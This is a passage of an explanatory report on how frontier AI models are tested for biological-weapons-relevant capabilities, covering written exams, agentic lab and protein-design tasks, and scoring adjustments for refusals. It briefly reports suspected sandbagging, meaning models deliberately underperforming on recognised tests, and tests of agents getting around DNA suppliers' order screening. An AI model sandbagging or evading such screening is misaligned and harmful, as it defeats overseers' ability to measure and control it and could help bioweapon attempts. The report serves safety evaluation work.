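| Open-ended | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |

The select-all figures are low because the candidate gets no credit for a partly correct set. If errors are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly with probability *p* gets a question with *n* statements right with probability *p*ⁿ. A guesser, with *p* = 0.5, gets about 3% of five-statement questions right. A fairly knowledgeable candidate with *p* = 0.8 would still get only 33% of five-statement questions and 11% of ten-statement questions right, so a candidate can know a good deal and still score low on a select-all test.

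Ho and Berg point out that models did better on open-ended questions than on select-all ones in SecureBio's virology test, even though open-ended questions are the hardest to guess. An open-ended answer needs to contain the right idea, whereas a select-all answer also requires judging every other statement in the list correctly. Open-ended answers are harder to mark, however, because someone has to decide in advance what counts as correct.

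### OpenAI's tests for its High threshold

OpenAI uses four written tests for its High threshold: three of its own, described here, and SecureBio's virology test. OpenAI used expert scores to derive an indicative threshold for each test.

ProtocolQA Open-Ended consists of 108 multiple-choice questions from FutureHouse's test that OpenAI converted to short-answer format. Nineteen PhD scientists with more than a year of wet-lab experience took it, and OpenAI set the indicative threshold at their 80th-percentile score, 54%. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% in September 2026. The multiple-choice version had largely stopped being useful more than a year earlier, so the answer options had probably helped models considerably.

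OpenAI designed TroubleshootingBench around protocols that an attacker could not simply look up. It asked scientists with PhDs in fields such as virology and genetics to write down procedures they had used themselves, and those who adapted a published protocol had to change several steps significantly. For each of the 52 procedures, the scientists then wrote three questions about a realistic mistake and the failed result it produced. Other experts reviewed the 156 questions. The threshold is 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score in a separate group of 12 PhD experts. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4%.

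OpenAI built the biorisk knowledge test with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. Its 60 multiple-choice questions, with four options each, cover all five stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the tacit-knowledge questions should be obscure to anyone outside the field. To answer them, a candidate would have to track down the researchers who wrote the relevant papers or know people who do the work. Only people who have tried a protocol should be able to answer the troubleshooting questions.

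OpenAI's expert baseline for this test is 80%, the share of questions for which the experts' most common answer is correct. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%, or 90% if refusals count as correct. GPT-Rosalind-6, a version of the same model that refuses fewer biology questions, scored 78.3% without that adjustment, according to Infobae. That is 47 of the 60 questions, one fewer than it needed to match the baseline.

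OpenAI has not published the questions in TroubleshootingBench or the biorisk knowledge test, which makes it less likely that a model saw the answers in training. However, outsiders cannot read sample questions to judge whether they are relevant, as they can with a public benchmark, so they have to rely on OpenAI's account.

Whether GPT-6 Astra passes one of these thresholds depends heavily on how hard the experts found the test. The model's unadjusted scores on ProtocolQA Open-Ended, TroubleshootingBench and the virology test range from 41% to 56%, while the thresholds range from 31% to 54%. After adjustment for refusals, it falls short on only one of the four tests, ProtocolQA Open-Ended, where the experts did better than on TroubleshootingBench or the virology test. A model can therefore score better than experts because it is very good, because the questions are unusually hard for people,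 or for both reasons.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the most influential of the written exams. SecureBio designed it to test practical virology, above all the ability to work out why an experiment has failed. Virologists with PhDs and some PhD candidates wrote and peer-reviewed its 322 questions, which cover topics including isolating viruses, modifying them genetically and growing tissue in culture. SecureBio chose methods with dual-use potential but left out general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

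Each question describes a laboratory situation in detail, sometimes with an image, and gives four to ten statements about it. SecureBio recommends the select-all format and gives credit only when the test-taker picks every correct statement and no incorrect ones. A random guesser would get about 6% of the four-statement questions right and about 0.1% of the ten-statement questions.

SecureBio recruited 36 virology experts to obtain a human baseline. Because a specialist in one family of viruses may know little about the methods used for another, SecureBio gave the experts questions from their own sub-areas. It also let them use the internet. They still averaged only 22.1%. OpenAI uses the score of an expert at the 78th percentile, rounded up to 31%, as its indicative threshold.

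The virologists' average of 22.1% is low largely because a question is marked correct only if every statement in it is judged correctly. If every question had six statements and errors were independent, a candidate who judged 78% of statements correctly would score about 22%, and one who judged 92% correctly would score about 61%. The difference between the experts and the newest models is large by either measure, but it looks less extreme when measured statement by statement. The questions are also so specialised that, in Ho and Berg's view, they approach the limits of what experts agree on.

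The baseline also comes from virologists working alone, whereas people in a laboratory can ask a colleague. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, has funded SecureBio to compare models with a team of experts. A team would probably score higher than its average member, because members can correct each other's mistakes.

Models reached the level of individual experts early. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, matched the median virologist. Scores have kept rising since.

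| Model | Date of report | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | June 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | About 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, pre-release version | December 2026 | About 61% |

The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 beat every virologist who had taken the test, which only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. On SecureBio's December 2026 chart, Claude Opus 5.5 is level with GPT-6.2 Astra at the top, so the rise in scores isn't confined to OpenAI's models.

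The VCT also seems to measure something more specific than general skill in biology. OpenAI gave GPT-Rosalind-5.5 extra training in the life sciences, though none specifically in virology. The resulting model matched or beat ordinary GPT-5.5 on every other biological test in its system card but did worse on the VCT.

SecureBio has since made an updated version, VCT-v2, which it describes as more resistant to shortcuts. A shortcut is any clue that lets a candidate find the answer without the knowledge the question is meant to test. For example, the true statements in a list may be longer and more carefully qualified, while the false ones contain words such as "always". Modern language models are very good at picking up such patterns.

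Even weak clues could inflate a score considerably, so a model might appear to match an expert without knowing any virology. A candidate that judged 70% of statements correctly from the wording alone would get about 17% of five-statement questions right, not far below the virologists' average.

Shortcuts don't seem to explain the recent scores. According to OpenAI's summary of SecureBio's results, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the original test and 57.7% on VCT-v2. SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both. A model that relied heavily on clues in the wording should have scored lower on VCT-v2, where SecureBio had reduced those clues, unless the new questions were easier in some other way.

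### SecureBio's three unpublished tests

SecureBio has built three more exams to cover areas the VCT leaves out. It keeps all three private (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026, *2025 in Review*).

The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) is modeled on the VCT but has no images. It focuses on laboratory methods for a few pathogens that an expert panel considered especially worrying. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 64.7%, better than every expert who took the test. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 66.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 65.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored modestly higher than GPT-6 Astra.

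The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers techniques that any molecular biology laboratory needs. It is less closely tied to weapons, but a novice who cannot do this basic work is unlikely to manage anything harder. GPT-5.5 scored 56.2%, again higher than every expert. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reported a score of about 60% for that model. GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra.

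World-Class Biology (WCB) has 96 open-ended questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, so it is more relevant to thresholds about helping experts than to those about helping novices. Markers check each answer against a list of points it must include and errors it must not contain. Only one expert did better than GPT-5.5, and that person answered just two questions.

Scores on WCB have moved both up and down. The pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% in April 2026, below GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 68% in June, which SecureBio described as about nine points above GPT-5.5. That implies about 59% for GPT-5.5, presumably from a later version or a different set-up, so version and set-up may account for several points. GPT-6 Astra then scored 59.2%. OpenAI corrected this from 61.6% because the model had been able to search the web and the models in the comparison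 had not. GPT-6.2 Astra scored lower still.

A falling score does not necessarily mean that a model knows less. GPT-6.2's scores on OpenAI's own tests for the High threshold also fell slightly. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi worries that models may recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether a drop reflects sandbagging, a real loss of ability or an ordinary change in training.

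### Which tests still separate models

A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. In practice this happens somewhat below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the answer key. Near that ceiling, a large improvement in ability may add only a point or two, and most of the difference between two models' scores may be noise.

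Developers sometimes use "saturated" more loosely. Anthropic called the VCT saturated in 2025 because models had outscored the human experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score at the time was 43.8%. Saturation at that level would have meant that about half of the questions were faulty, which they considered implausible after such an extensive review. The best score later rose to 61%, which showed that the test had not been saturated.

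OpenAI believes TroubleshootingBench may be approaching saturation and is considering retiring it. Yet GPT-6 Astra scored only 48.4%, and 63.5% even with every refusal counted as correct. Unless many of the remaining questions are flawed, a better model could still score considerably higher. OpenAI may also retire the biorisk knowledge test. The case for retiring that test is stronger, because an adjusted score of 90% leaves room for only six more correct answers.

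A test can also still distinguish between models after its threshold has stopped being useful for decisions. OpenAI's threshold for the VCT is 31%, which o3 had already passed in 2025 and every leading model now passes easily. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about three percentage points higher on the test than GPT-6 Astra, a difference of roughly ten questions out of 322, but a developer that wanted to use the VCT to identify a new level of danger would need a higher threshold.

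WMDP-Bio and the multiple-choice parts of LAB-Bench are largely saturated. The VCT and WCB still distinguish between successive models, and WCB scores have varied by about 15 points within a year. HPCT distinguishes less well between the newest models, because OpenAI's models have recently scored within about two points of each other.

Comparisons of this kind used to be difficult because developers ran different tests in different ways. In 2025 Ho and Berg complained that outsiders rarely knew how one company's model would perform on another company's test. In June 2026 SecureBio partly solved this problem by launching a public dashboard. The dashboard covers models from nine companies over more than three years and uses the same settings for each evaluation. SecureBio intends it partly to help notice when a test saturates.

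### What a high score leaves open

Ho and Berg argue that a high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because written exams don't test hands-on skill or access to a well-equipped laboratory. This limitation makes saturation a more serious problem.

They consider the VCT much more informative than WMDP or LAB-Bench because it covers practical problems that are hard to look up. But even the VCT gives the test-taker a clear description of what happened. A novice may not notice the important detail or know what to report, and a model can diagnose a failure only from what the user tells it.

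Ho and Berg accept only part of the sceptical case. They note that expert virologists don't seem to rank physical skill far above the other obstacles, and that many people already have access to laboratories. Much tacit knowledge can also be put into words. Cai reported that SecureBio's researchers had validated AI-generated protocols in real laboratories. This suggests that written advice can work in practice, though not that a novice could follow it.

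The main argument for written exams is that low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. A chatbot can help a novice only by giving useful answers. If it fails most questions about laboratory problems, it is unlikely to help much, and the developer has little reason to pay for a slow and expensive trial with people. A high score means the model might help, but doesn't show whether a novice could use its answers. Exams are also cheap enough to repeat during training, so developers can find out early that a model needs closer study.

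A low score is reassuring only if the model performed as well as it could and the questions covered the relevant knowledge. A low score on just one of several tests is not enough reassurance either. OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as High even though it fell short of the threshold on ProtocolQA Open-Ended, because it exceeded the other three thresholds when refusals were counted as correct. Infobae reported that OpenAI also acknowledged, with GPT-Rosalind-6, that its tests measure specific abilities and don't fully assess a model's capacity to cause biological harm.

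Written exams are therefore no longer much use for ruling out danger in the most capable models. Ho and Berg reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They did not think the tests provided strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they considered Anthropic's precautionary safeguards for Claude Opus 4 largely justified. The exams can still rule out danger in weaker models and show when a new model has made an unexpected jump, but evidence of real uplift has to come from trials with people.

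The table lists the written tests as of December 2026, with the most recent specific scores. OpenAI counts refusals as wrong answers, while SecureBio excludes refused questions from its scores.

| Test | Format | Expert baseline | Latest score | Does it still separate models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 multiple-choice questions | Models had passed experts by mid-2025 | Near the ceiling in 2025 | No |
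| LAB-Bench: ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios | Multiple choice | Models had passed experts by mid-2025 | Near the ceiling in 2025 | No |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 short-answer questions | 54% (80th percentile of 19 scientists) | 41.4% (GPT-6 Astra) | Yes |
| OpenAI's biorisk knowledge test | 60 multiple-choice questions | 80% (experts' most common answers) | 78.3% (GPT-Rosalind-6) | Barely; OpenAI may retire it |
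| TroubleshootingBench | 156 short-answer questions | 36.4% (80th percentile of 12 experts) | 48.4% (GPT-6 Astra) | Probably, though OpenAI may retire it |
| VCT | 322 select-all questions | 22.1% (average of 36 virologists) | About 61% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | Yes |
| HPCT | Text-only, modelled on the VCT | GPT-5.5 beat every expert | 65.9% (GPT-6 Astra); GPT-6.2 Astra slightly higher | Only weakly among the newest |
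| MBCT | Text-only, modelled on the VCT | GPT-5.5 beat every expert | About 60% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Yes |
| WCB | 96 open-ended questions | GPT-5.5 beat all but one expert, who answered two questions | 59.2% (GPT-6 Astra); GPT-6.2 Astra lower | Yes |

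## Tests in which the model carries out biological work on a computer

A written exam measures the advice a model can give, but the newest models can also act on that advice. A model with access to software tools, which developers call an agent, can write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have reported tests in which an agent completes a biological task on a computer and produces something an evaluator can check, such as a DNA design, a working program or a set of predictions.

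Mueller and Donoughe describe these tests as moving beyond the question "does the model know biology" to whether the model meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. Even with excellent advice, a novice may need years of training in programming and data analysis to carry out a computational step. An agent can do that step for them. An expert mainly gains time and the chance to try more designs than a small team could manage. The tests are therefore relevant to OpenAI's Critical threshold as well as its High threshold.

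### How evaluators build such a test

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes three tasks that several large developers have used. In one, the model must write a program for a liquid-handling robot, which moves measured amounts of fluid between small containers. The program should make the robot join several pieces of DNA, a routine procedure in molecular biology.

The evaluator gives the model a written assignment and a closed computer environment. The environment contains a command line, Python, biology packages, web search and the manufacturer's simulator, where the model can test its program. When the model submits a final version, a scoring program checks it against fixed criteria: whether the code runs, moves the right volumes of the right liquids, and incubates the mixture correctly.

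Automatic scoring is consistent and inexpensive, so evaluators can run each task repeatedly on every new model. However, the scoring program checks only what its designers thought of, and some work has no single correct result. LABBench2, a newer version of the LAB-Bench exam, uses fixed checks for some parts and a second language model as judge for others, according to Inspect Evals' *LABBench2*, an entry in a public catalogue of AI tests. Evaluators can run it on a bare model, on a model with its provider's tools, or on an agent in a closed environment, and compare the results to see how much the tools contribute.

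For a human baseline, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology and at least two years of Python. Each had up to five hours per task and received $200 for finishing it. Liu and colleagues prohibited the use of AI and checked for it by using screenshots and comparing the biologists' answers with model-written answers.

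Liu and colleagues recommend seven principles for benchmarks of this type. The tasks should measure abilities that matter for misuse without spreading dangerous information, let the model use tools, cover a variety of abilities, and match successive steps on a path to harm. Scoring should be objective and fast, and the benchmark should include a precisely specified human baseline. Matching a path to harm is the hardest principle to satisfy, and ABC-Bench's designers acknowledge that it covers only a few steps of one path.

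### Agents against experts on ABC-Bench

On the robot task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got perfect scores in all ten runs, while nine human experts averaged 20%. On another task, designing DNA fragments that fit together into a longer sequence, Claude Opus 4.6 refused more than half of the problems but got a perfect score on the ones it attempted. Twelve experts averaged 33% on that task. SecureBio also tests, in ABC-Bench and separately, whether agents can get around the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.

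As with the written exams, the low expert scores partly reflect how hard the tasks were. Each task requires both biology and programming, and the experts made mistakes in both, even though Liu and colleagues corrected simple typing errors in the experts' code before scoring it. The experts spent 175 hours in total, about five per submission, which suggests that many used all the time they had. A biologist with a free week and a colleague who programs would probably do much better. The comparison shows that an agent can beat a qualified person working alone under a time limit, which is still a serious result if a novice would otherwise have no qualified person to help.

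Models did best on tasks whose methods were well documented in papers and manuals, and worse when they had to devise a method themselves. Liu and colleagues conclude that models are weaker at using their knowledge creatively. This weakness matters more for the threshold on novel threats than for the one on known threats.

Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task on a real machine. A person gave o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, the instructions for a commercial kit and webcam pictures of the robot, and told it where the materials were. The model worked out the volumes and wrote the program. When the program failed to load, the person gave the model the error message, and it usually fixed the problem in one attempt. Sequencing confirmed that the robot joined the DNA correctly in all three experiments.

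The model succeeded more often on the real machine than in the simulated test. Liu and colleagues suspect that it did not always check its work in the simulator, whereas on the real machine it kept receiving errors until the program ran. A computer-based test can therefore understate what a model would achieve with an ordinary amount of human help. But the model worked with a purchased kit in a functioning laboratory, where people set up the robot and checked the product. The experiment shows that good code can work on real laboratory equipment, but it does not show that a novice could do the laboratory work.

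### Rebuilding published tools and inventing new ones

Another SecureBio test, ReproBAIT, measures how well an agent can rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers that describe it. A score of 100% means that the rebuilt tool performs as well as the published one. In SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, a railfree variant (a test version without biological safeguards) scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the task.

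The bottom of the range, 77.9%, is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on what guessing would score. Suppose a published tool answers yes-or-no questions about proteins and gets 80% of them right. A rebuilt tool at 77.9% of that baseline gets about 62% right, which is closer to the 50% expected from guessing than to the original tool's score. On a measure where guessing scores zero, the same 77.9% would mean that the agent had recovered most of the tool's ability. The percentages therefore can't be assumed comparable without knowing the measure used for each task.

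Rebuilding a tool mostly tests careful reading and engineering. OpenAI's EUREKA-Bench goes further by having the model develop its own methods for prediction problems in computational biology, such as what an enzyme does, how stable a protein is, and which bacteria a given virus can infect. OpenAI measures how accurately each method predicts results that the model has not seen and grades its novelty separately, according to the passages of the GPT-6.2 system card that Turner quotes.

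OpenAI includes novelty on the grounds that scientific creativity could open routes to a threat that nobody has thought to test for. Grading novelty and accuracy separately makes sense because a novel method that predicts badly is useless, and an accurate method may just be a textbook one. The accuracy grade is more reliable because reasonable experts can disagree about how far a method departs from existing work.

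### Predicting the result of an experiment

A model that could predict which changes to a protein or a gene will work would spare both biologists and people with bad intentions many failed experiments. OpenAI therefore tests prediction directly. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists four such tests alongside the written exams for High. One concerns the protein shell of AAV, a virus that gene therapists use to carry DNA into cells, and another the function of SHP2, a human enzyme. The other two involve a coronavirus and the viruses that infect bacteria.

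Developers can mark these predictions automatically against experimental data. However, much of the data in biology is public, so the model may have already read the answer. OpenAI designed Bio-Probe to avoid this problem. It collected 21 experimental results from seven academics who had run the experiments in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet made the results public. The model receives the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

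Unpublished results guard against memorisation better than private questions about published science do, but they are scarce, and Bio-Probe has only 21 hypotheses. A model that picked the right side on 14 of them would score two-thirds, but coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in eleven, and the plausible range for the model's true accuracy would run from roughly 43% to 85%. Results from the same laboratory may also resemble one another, in which case the set provides less evidence than 21 independent results would. OpenAI calls Bio-Probe exploratory, and the set is too small for it to be much more than that.

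On a test of genomic data analysis, GPT-Rosalind-6 succeeded on 37.7% of first attempts, up from 16.7% for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, Infobae reported. On tasks contributed by practising scientists, the score rose from 44.0% to 61.3%. These are OpenAI's own figures, at the largest reasoning budget it tried, and the genomics set-up differed from the one customers use. OpenAI gave GPT-Rosalind-6 no training in biology beyond that of GPT-6 Astra, so the improvement over its predecessor probably reflects general progress in reasoning and coding. Developers therefore can't assume that a model's biological ability will stay the same if they add no biological data.

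### A simulated laboratory

Most of these tasks end within hours. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra could manage a simulated project that would take weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms that stood in for dangerous ones, then design a two-stage assessment to confirm its first findings. It had to plan the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret data, all without further guidance once a run had started.

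Of the tests in this section, Sequitur's comes closest to a whole project, and it also makes the most assumptions. The simulated facility was advanced and well resourced, so the test is better evidence of how much a model could help a capable laboratory than of how much it could help a novice in a garage. The simulation can also include only the mistakes that its designers programmed. If they left out problems that can ruin a real experiment, such as a contaminated bottle or an unsteady hand, the model isn't tested on handling them.

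Sequitur found large improvements in GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas SecureBio's results were mixed. thezvi again suspects sandbagging. A less worrying explanation, compatible with sandbagging, is that the two evaluators measured different things. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a gain of nine percentage points over GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, a general test of scientific work at a command line. A model that has become better at long computer tasks could do much better on Sequitur's project without knowing any more virology.

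OpenAI has not yet set an indicative threshold for Sequitur's test, so it can say that the model completes more of the project than before, but not whether that is too much.

### When a general model runs the design tools

Specialised biological tools are difficult to use, which has so far limited who can use them. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) lists the skills required, which include choosing the right tool, preparing the input, writing scripts, interpreting technical output and connecting several tools into one workflow. An agent could make the tools accessible to more people just by doing this clerical and computational work, without advancing biology. The forum cites a RAND assessment from June 2026 in which agents could already select and operate several biological tools at a basic level. In pre-release tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio found that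 the model excelled at protein-design workflows and at rebuilding published tools.

The makers of some biological tools limit who may use them or leave sensitive data out of the training, and an agent that can rebuild a tool weakens this second barrier. The forum warns that agents may be able to approximate a restricted tool from papers, documentation and open software, or restore abilities that its makers left out. It therefore wants developers to test models and tools together, since testing either alone could miss the danger. ReproBAIT is an early test of this kind.

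The forum distinguishes between agents lowering the barrier to entry, by giving untrained people access to existing tools, and raising the ceiling of harm, by helping experts design or optimise something they could not have made otherwise. Evidence for a lower barrier is currently stronger, because it follows fairly directly from agents operating and rebuilding tools. A higher ceiling requires designs that work, and a workflow that runs without errors can still produce useless molecules.

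A general model might also design proteins itself, without a specialised tool. This would have mixed effects on safety. Controls on specialised tools would matter less, because people could get the same help elsewhere. But OpenAI or Anthropic can monitor and block requests to its own models, which nobody can do with an open-source tool, so developers would see more design work if it moved to commercial chatbots. That advantage disappears for models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's. *General-Purpose Large Language Models, such as DeepSeek V3.2, Have Evolved Protein Design*, a preprint, explores two protein-engineering problems with a DeepSeek model that has no special training in biology.

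### OpenAI's protein-design preprint

In November 2026 OpenAI published a preprint titled *GPT-6 as a Universal Foundation Model for Protein Biology*. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and their order helps determine the shape the chain folds into. A designer usually starts with a job for the protein, then looks for a shape that would do it and a sequence that would fold into that shape. Specialised models have made both searches practical. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, the company's general models can now generate shapes and sequences using only reasoning and ordinary code.

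OpenAI first compared its models with specialised ones on tasks done on a computer. These included designing small proteins that attach to a given target, building a protein around a specified feature, and ranking changes to a sequence by their effect on stability or binding. OpenAI's latest models matched or outperformed the specialised ones on most tasks, but remained clearly weak at predicting the complete structure of a protein. Some of the best results came from an internal research model, not from GPT-6.2.

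Researchers could also steer the designs in plain language. When they specified where a protein should attach to its target and how many coils or strands it should contain, the internal model followed the instructions almost perfectly. They could switch to a new task by changing the prompt, whereas a specialised model may need new software or more training. This convenience may affect who can use such tools more than a small difference in accuracy does.

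OpenAI then worked with a partner, Onava, on laboratory tests of proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs. The proteins showed evidence of binding (attaching to the intended target) across five targets. Antibodies the model redesigned also kept their ability to bind.

The laboratory result is more convincing than the computer scores because the proteins were physically made and some of them worked. However, specialised models helped supply sequences and choose which candidates to test, so the successes cannot be credited to GPT-6.2 alone. The success rate also depends on that selection and on how difficult the targets are. Measuring the general model's own contribution would require comparing it with a specialised tool on the same targets, with the same selection process and number of laboratory tests.

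Binding is also an early step in making a useful drug and far from causing harm, since a protein can attach to its target and do nothing further. The preprint is good evidence that general models are becoming capable protein designers, but only weak evidence about their ability to help make weapons. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that developers can assess a chatbot's biological capabilities from its answers in conversation alone.

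### How much one successful step proves

A high score on these tests shows that a model can complete a bounded digital task under the conditions of the test. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* cautions that computer evaluations of protein models are "often of limited value" because it is unclear whether better scores mean greater usefulness in the real world.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) notes that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps. If a project had ten independent steps and a person using a model had a 90% chance of completing each one, the project would succeed only about 35% of the time. With a 99% chance at each step, it would succeed about 90% of the time. Small improvements near the top of a benchmark can therefore reflect a large increase in the chance of success, but only if the benchmark covers every step. If it leaves out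 a step that the person cannot complete, such as getting access to a laboratory, the project would fail however high the scores on the other steps were.

An attacker can improve the odds of success by making repeated attempts. At GPT-Rosalind-6's success rate of 37.7% in genomic analysis, three independent attempts would produce at least one correct answer about 76% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, and the user must also be able to tell which answer is right. A crash shows that a program has failed, but it takes an experiment to tell a wrong prediction about a protein from a correct one.

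The yardsticks differ so much that even two scores of 80% could mean unrelated things.

| Test | What the model produces | What the evaluator compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| ABC-Bench, robot task | A program for a laboratory robot | Fixed criteria; nine experts averaged 20% |
| ABC-Bench, fragment design | A set of DNA fragments | Fixed criteria; 12 experts averaged 33% |
| ReproBAIT | A rebuilt biological AI tool | The published tool's performance |
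| EUREKA-Bench | A new prediction method | Results the model has not seen, plus a separate grade for novelty |
| Bio-Probe | Probabilities for hypotheses | 21 unpublished experimental results |
| Sequitur's laboratory test | A simulated project lasting weeks | No indicative threshold yet |

Liu and colleagues ran each model ten times on each of three tasks, and a task contains up to ten variations. This repetition gives a fairly precise estimate of how well a model does on those tasks, but little evidence of how it would do on a fourth. A developer could also raise a model's score sharply by fixing one recurring error, such as a misunderstanding of the robot's software, without improving the model's skill in biology.

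Scores are also hard to interpret without a human baseline. If a model predicted 70% of experimental results correctly, that would be alarming if specialists managed 55% but unremarkable if they managed 85%. An evaluator could get the missing baseline for Bio-Probe by giving the same background and hypotheses to biologists who had not seen the results. This comparison would show whether the model might add to experts' work, but not how much a novice would gain, because a novice has to decide what to ask the agent for and whether to believe its output.

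## Correcting scores for refusals, tools and weak effort

A test score records what a model did under one set of conditions, and poorly chosen conditions can hide much of its ability. The model may refuse questions it could have answered, lack a tool that real users have, get too little time to reason, or be an early version of the one the developer later releases. Evaluators call their efforts to get a model's best performance "elicitation".

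Weak elicitation matters most when a developer takes a low score as reassurance. A determined user can spend months learning how to get the most from a model, while SecureBio had 18 days between receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best results from the model, but SecureBio kept control of its methods. Developers' advice is useful because they know their models best, but a developer that hopes to release a model soon has little to gain from a higher score.

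### Choosing which version to test

Developers save snapshots of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Testing an early checkpoint leaves more time to prepare safeguards, but later changes can alter the result. SecureBio saw this with GPT-6.2 Astra when it tested whether an agent could get around the checks on DNA orders. OpenAI had switched off its classifiers, separate programs that block requests and answers they classify as dangerous. An early variant of the model refused only 2.1% of the requests, although previous OpenAI checkpoints had refused all of them under the same conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

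Counting refusals takes some judgement. In some runs, the early variant replaced the dangerous part of the request with something harmless and kept helping. SecureBio warned that this help could still transfer to harmful inputs, so recording such a run as a refusal would have made the model look safer than it was.

A 100% refusal rate is a good sign for the safeguards, but it gives evaluators no answers to score. They therefore ask developers for a helpful-only (or railfree) model, a test version without the training that makes the released model refuse. The railfree GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% on the test involving DNA orders, slightly below the railfree GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. The released version's refusals could not have shown how good the model was at the task.

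A helpful-only score shows what a model could do if its safeguards failed or if the developer lifted them for a vetted user, rather than what an ordinary customer can get from it at release. Comparing the helpful-only and safeguarded versions is clearest when both come from the same checkpoint. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio tested what it understood to be the launch candidate and a railfree version of the same checkpoint, so extra training could not explain a difference between them.

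### Search, reasoning time and repeated attempts

OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's World-Class Biology score from 61.6% to 59.2% because of a set-up error involving web search. Infobae dates the correction to 30 October 2026. In September, OpenAI had also revised the model's results on HealthBench, a set of health evaluations, because of a misconfiguration.

The correction to World-Class Biology changes the score by the equivalent of just over two of the test's 96 questions. Even a correction this small can matter, because evaluators often compare models that differ by only a few points, as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra do on the VCT.

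The lower score is right for comparing GPT-6 Astra with the other models, which could not search. It is less suitable for judging how much the model could help a member of the public, who can use the web. An evaluator interested in both questions would test every model with and without search.

The time a model has to reason also affects its score. SecureBio used a very high reasoning setting, "xhigh", for its pre-release tests of GPT-5.5. OpenAI published results for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 next to those of GPT-5.5 Pro, which has roughly ten times the inference budget, the computing power a model can use to produce its answers. OpenAI expected GPT-5.5 Pro to do better in some areas. But the two models also differed in training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the larger budget. To measure that effect, an evaluator would have to run one model at several budgets. If the score was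 still rising at the largest budget, the model could probably do better than its highest measured score.

An evaluator also has to decide how many times to ask each question and how to combine the answers. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question 32 times, choosing the right option 14 times and each of the three wrong options six times. It earns 44% of the credit if the evaluator averages all attempts, and full credit if only its most frequent answer counts. A model that chose one wrong option 14 times and the right one ten times would earn 31% under the first method and nothing under the second. Counting only the most frequent answer keeps occasional slips from lowering the score and occasional lucky guesses from raising it.

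A more generous rule gives credit if any attempt succeeds. It makes no sense for multiple-choice questions, because someone guessing at random would almost certainly pick the right option at least once in 32 tries. It suits tasks whose results the user can check, such as writing a program.

A model's answers should be scored by the same rule as people's answers. OpenAI does this on its biorisk knowledge test, where it compares the experts' most common answers with the model's most frequent answer over 32 attempts. The model's average score on single attempts would be a poor match for that baseline.

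### Why GPT-Rosalind-6 crossed the line

GPT-Rosalind-6 is an example of how correcting for refusals can change a test result. The figures here come from Infobae's report on the system card OpenAI published in October 2026.

On the biorisk knowledge test, the model answered 47 of 60 questions correctly (78.3%), one short of the indicative threshold of 80%. OpenAI then counted refusals as correct, because safety training might be hiding some of the model's ability. This raised the score to 85.0% (51 questions), three questions above the threshold.

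Correcting for refusals raised GPT-Rosalind-6's score from 78.3% to 85.0%, a gain of 6.7 points, although the model refused 9.4% of the time. The two figures probably differ because the refusal rate is measured over attempts and the score over questions. A refusal rate of 9.4% would mean 5.6 of the 60 questions, which is not a whole number, so it is probably an average over all 1,920 attempts. The score contains a single verdict for each question, which a few refusals among 32 attempts may not change.

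An invented example with three questions shows the effect. All the wrong attempts at a question choose the same wrong option.

| Question | Right | Wrong | Refused | Verdict before correction | Verdict after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 0 | 8 | Correct | Correct |
| B | 6 | 2 | 24 | Incorrect | Correct |
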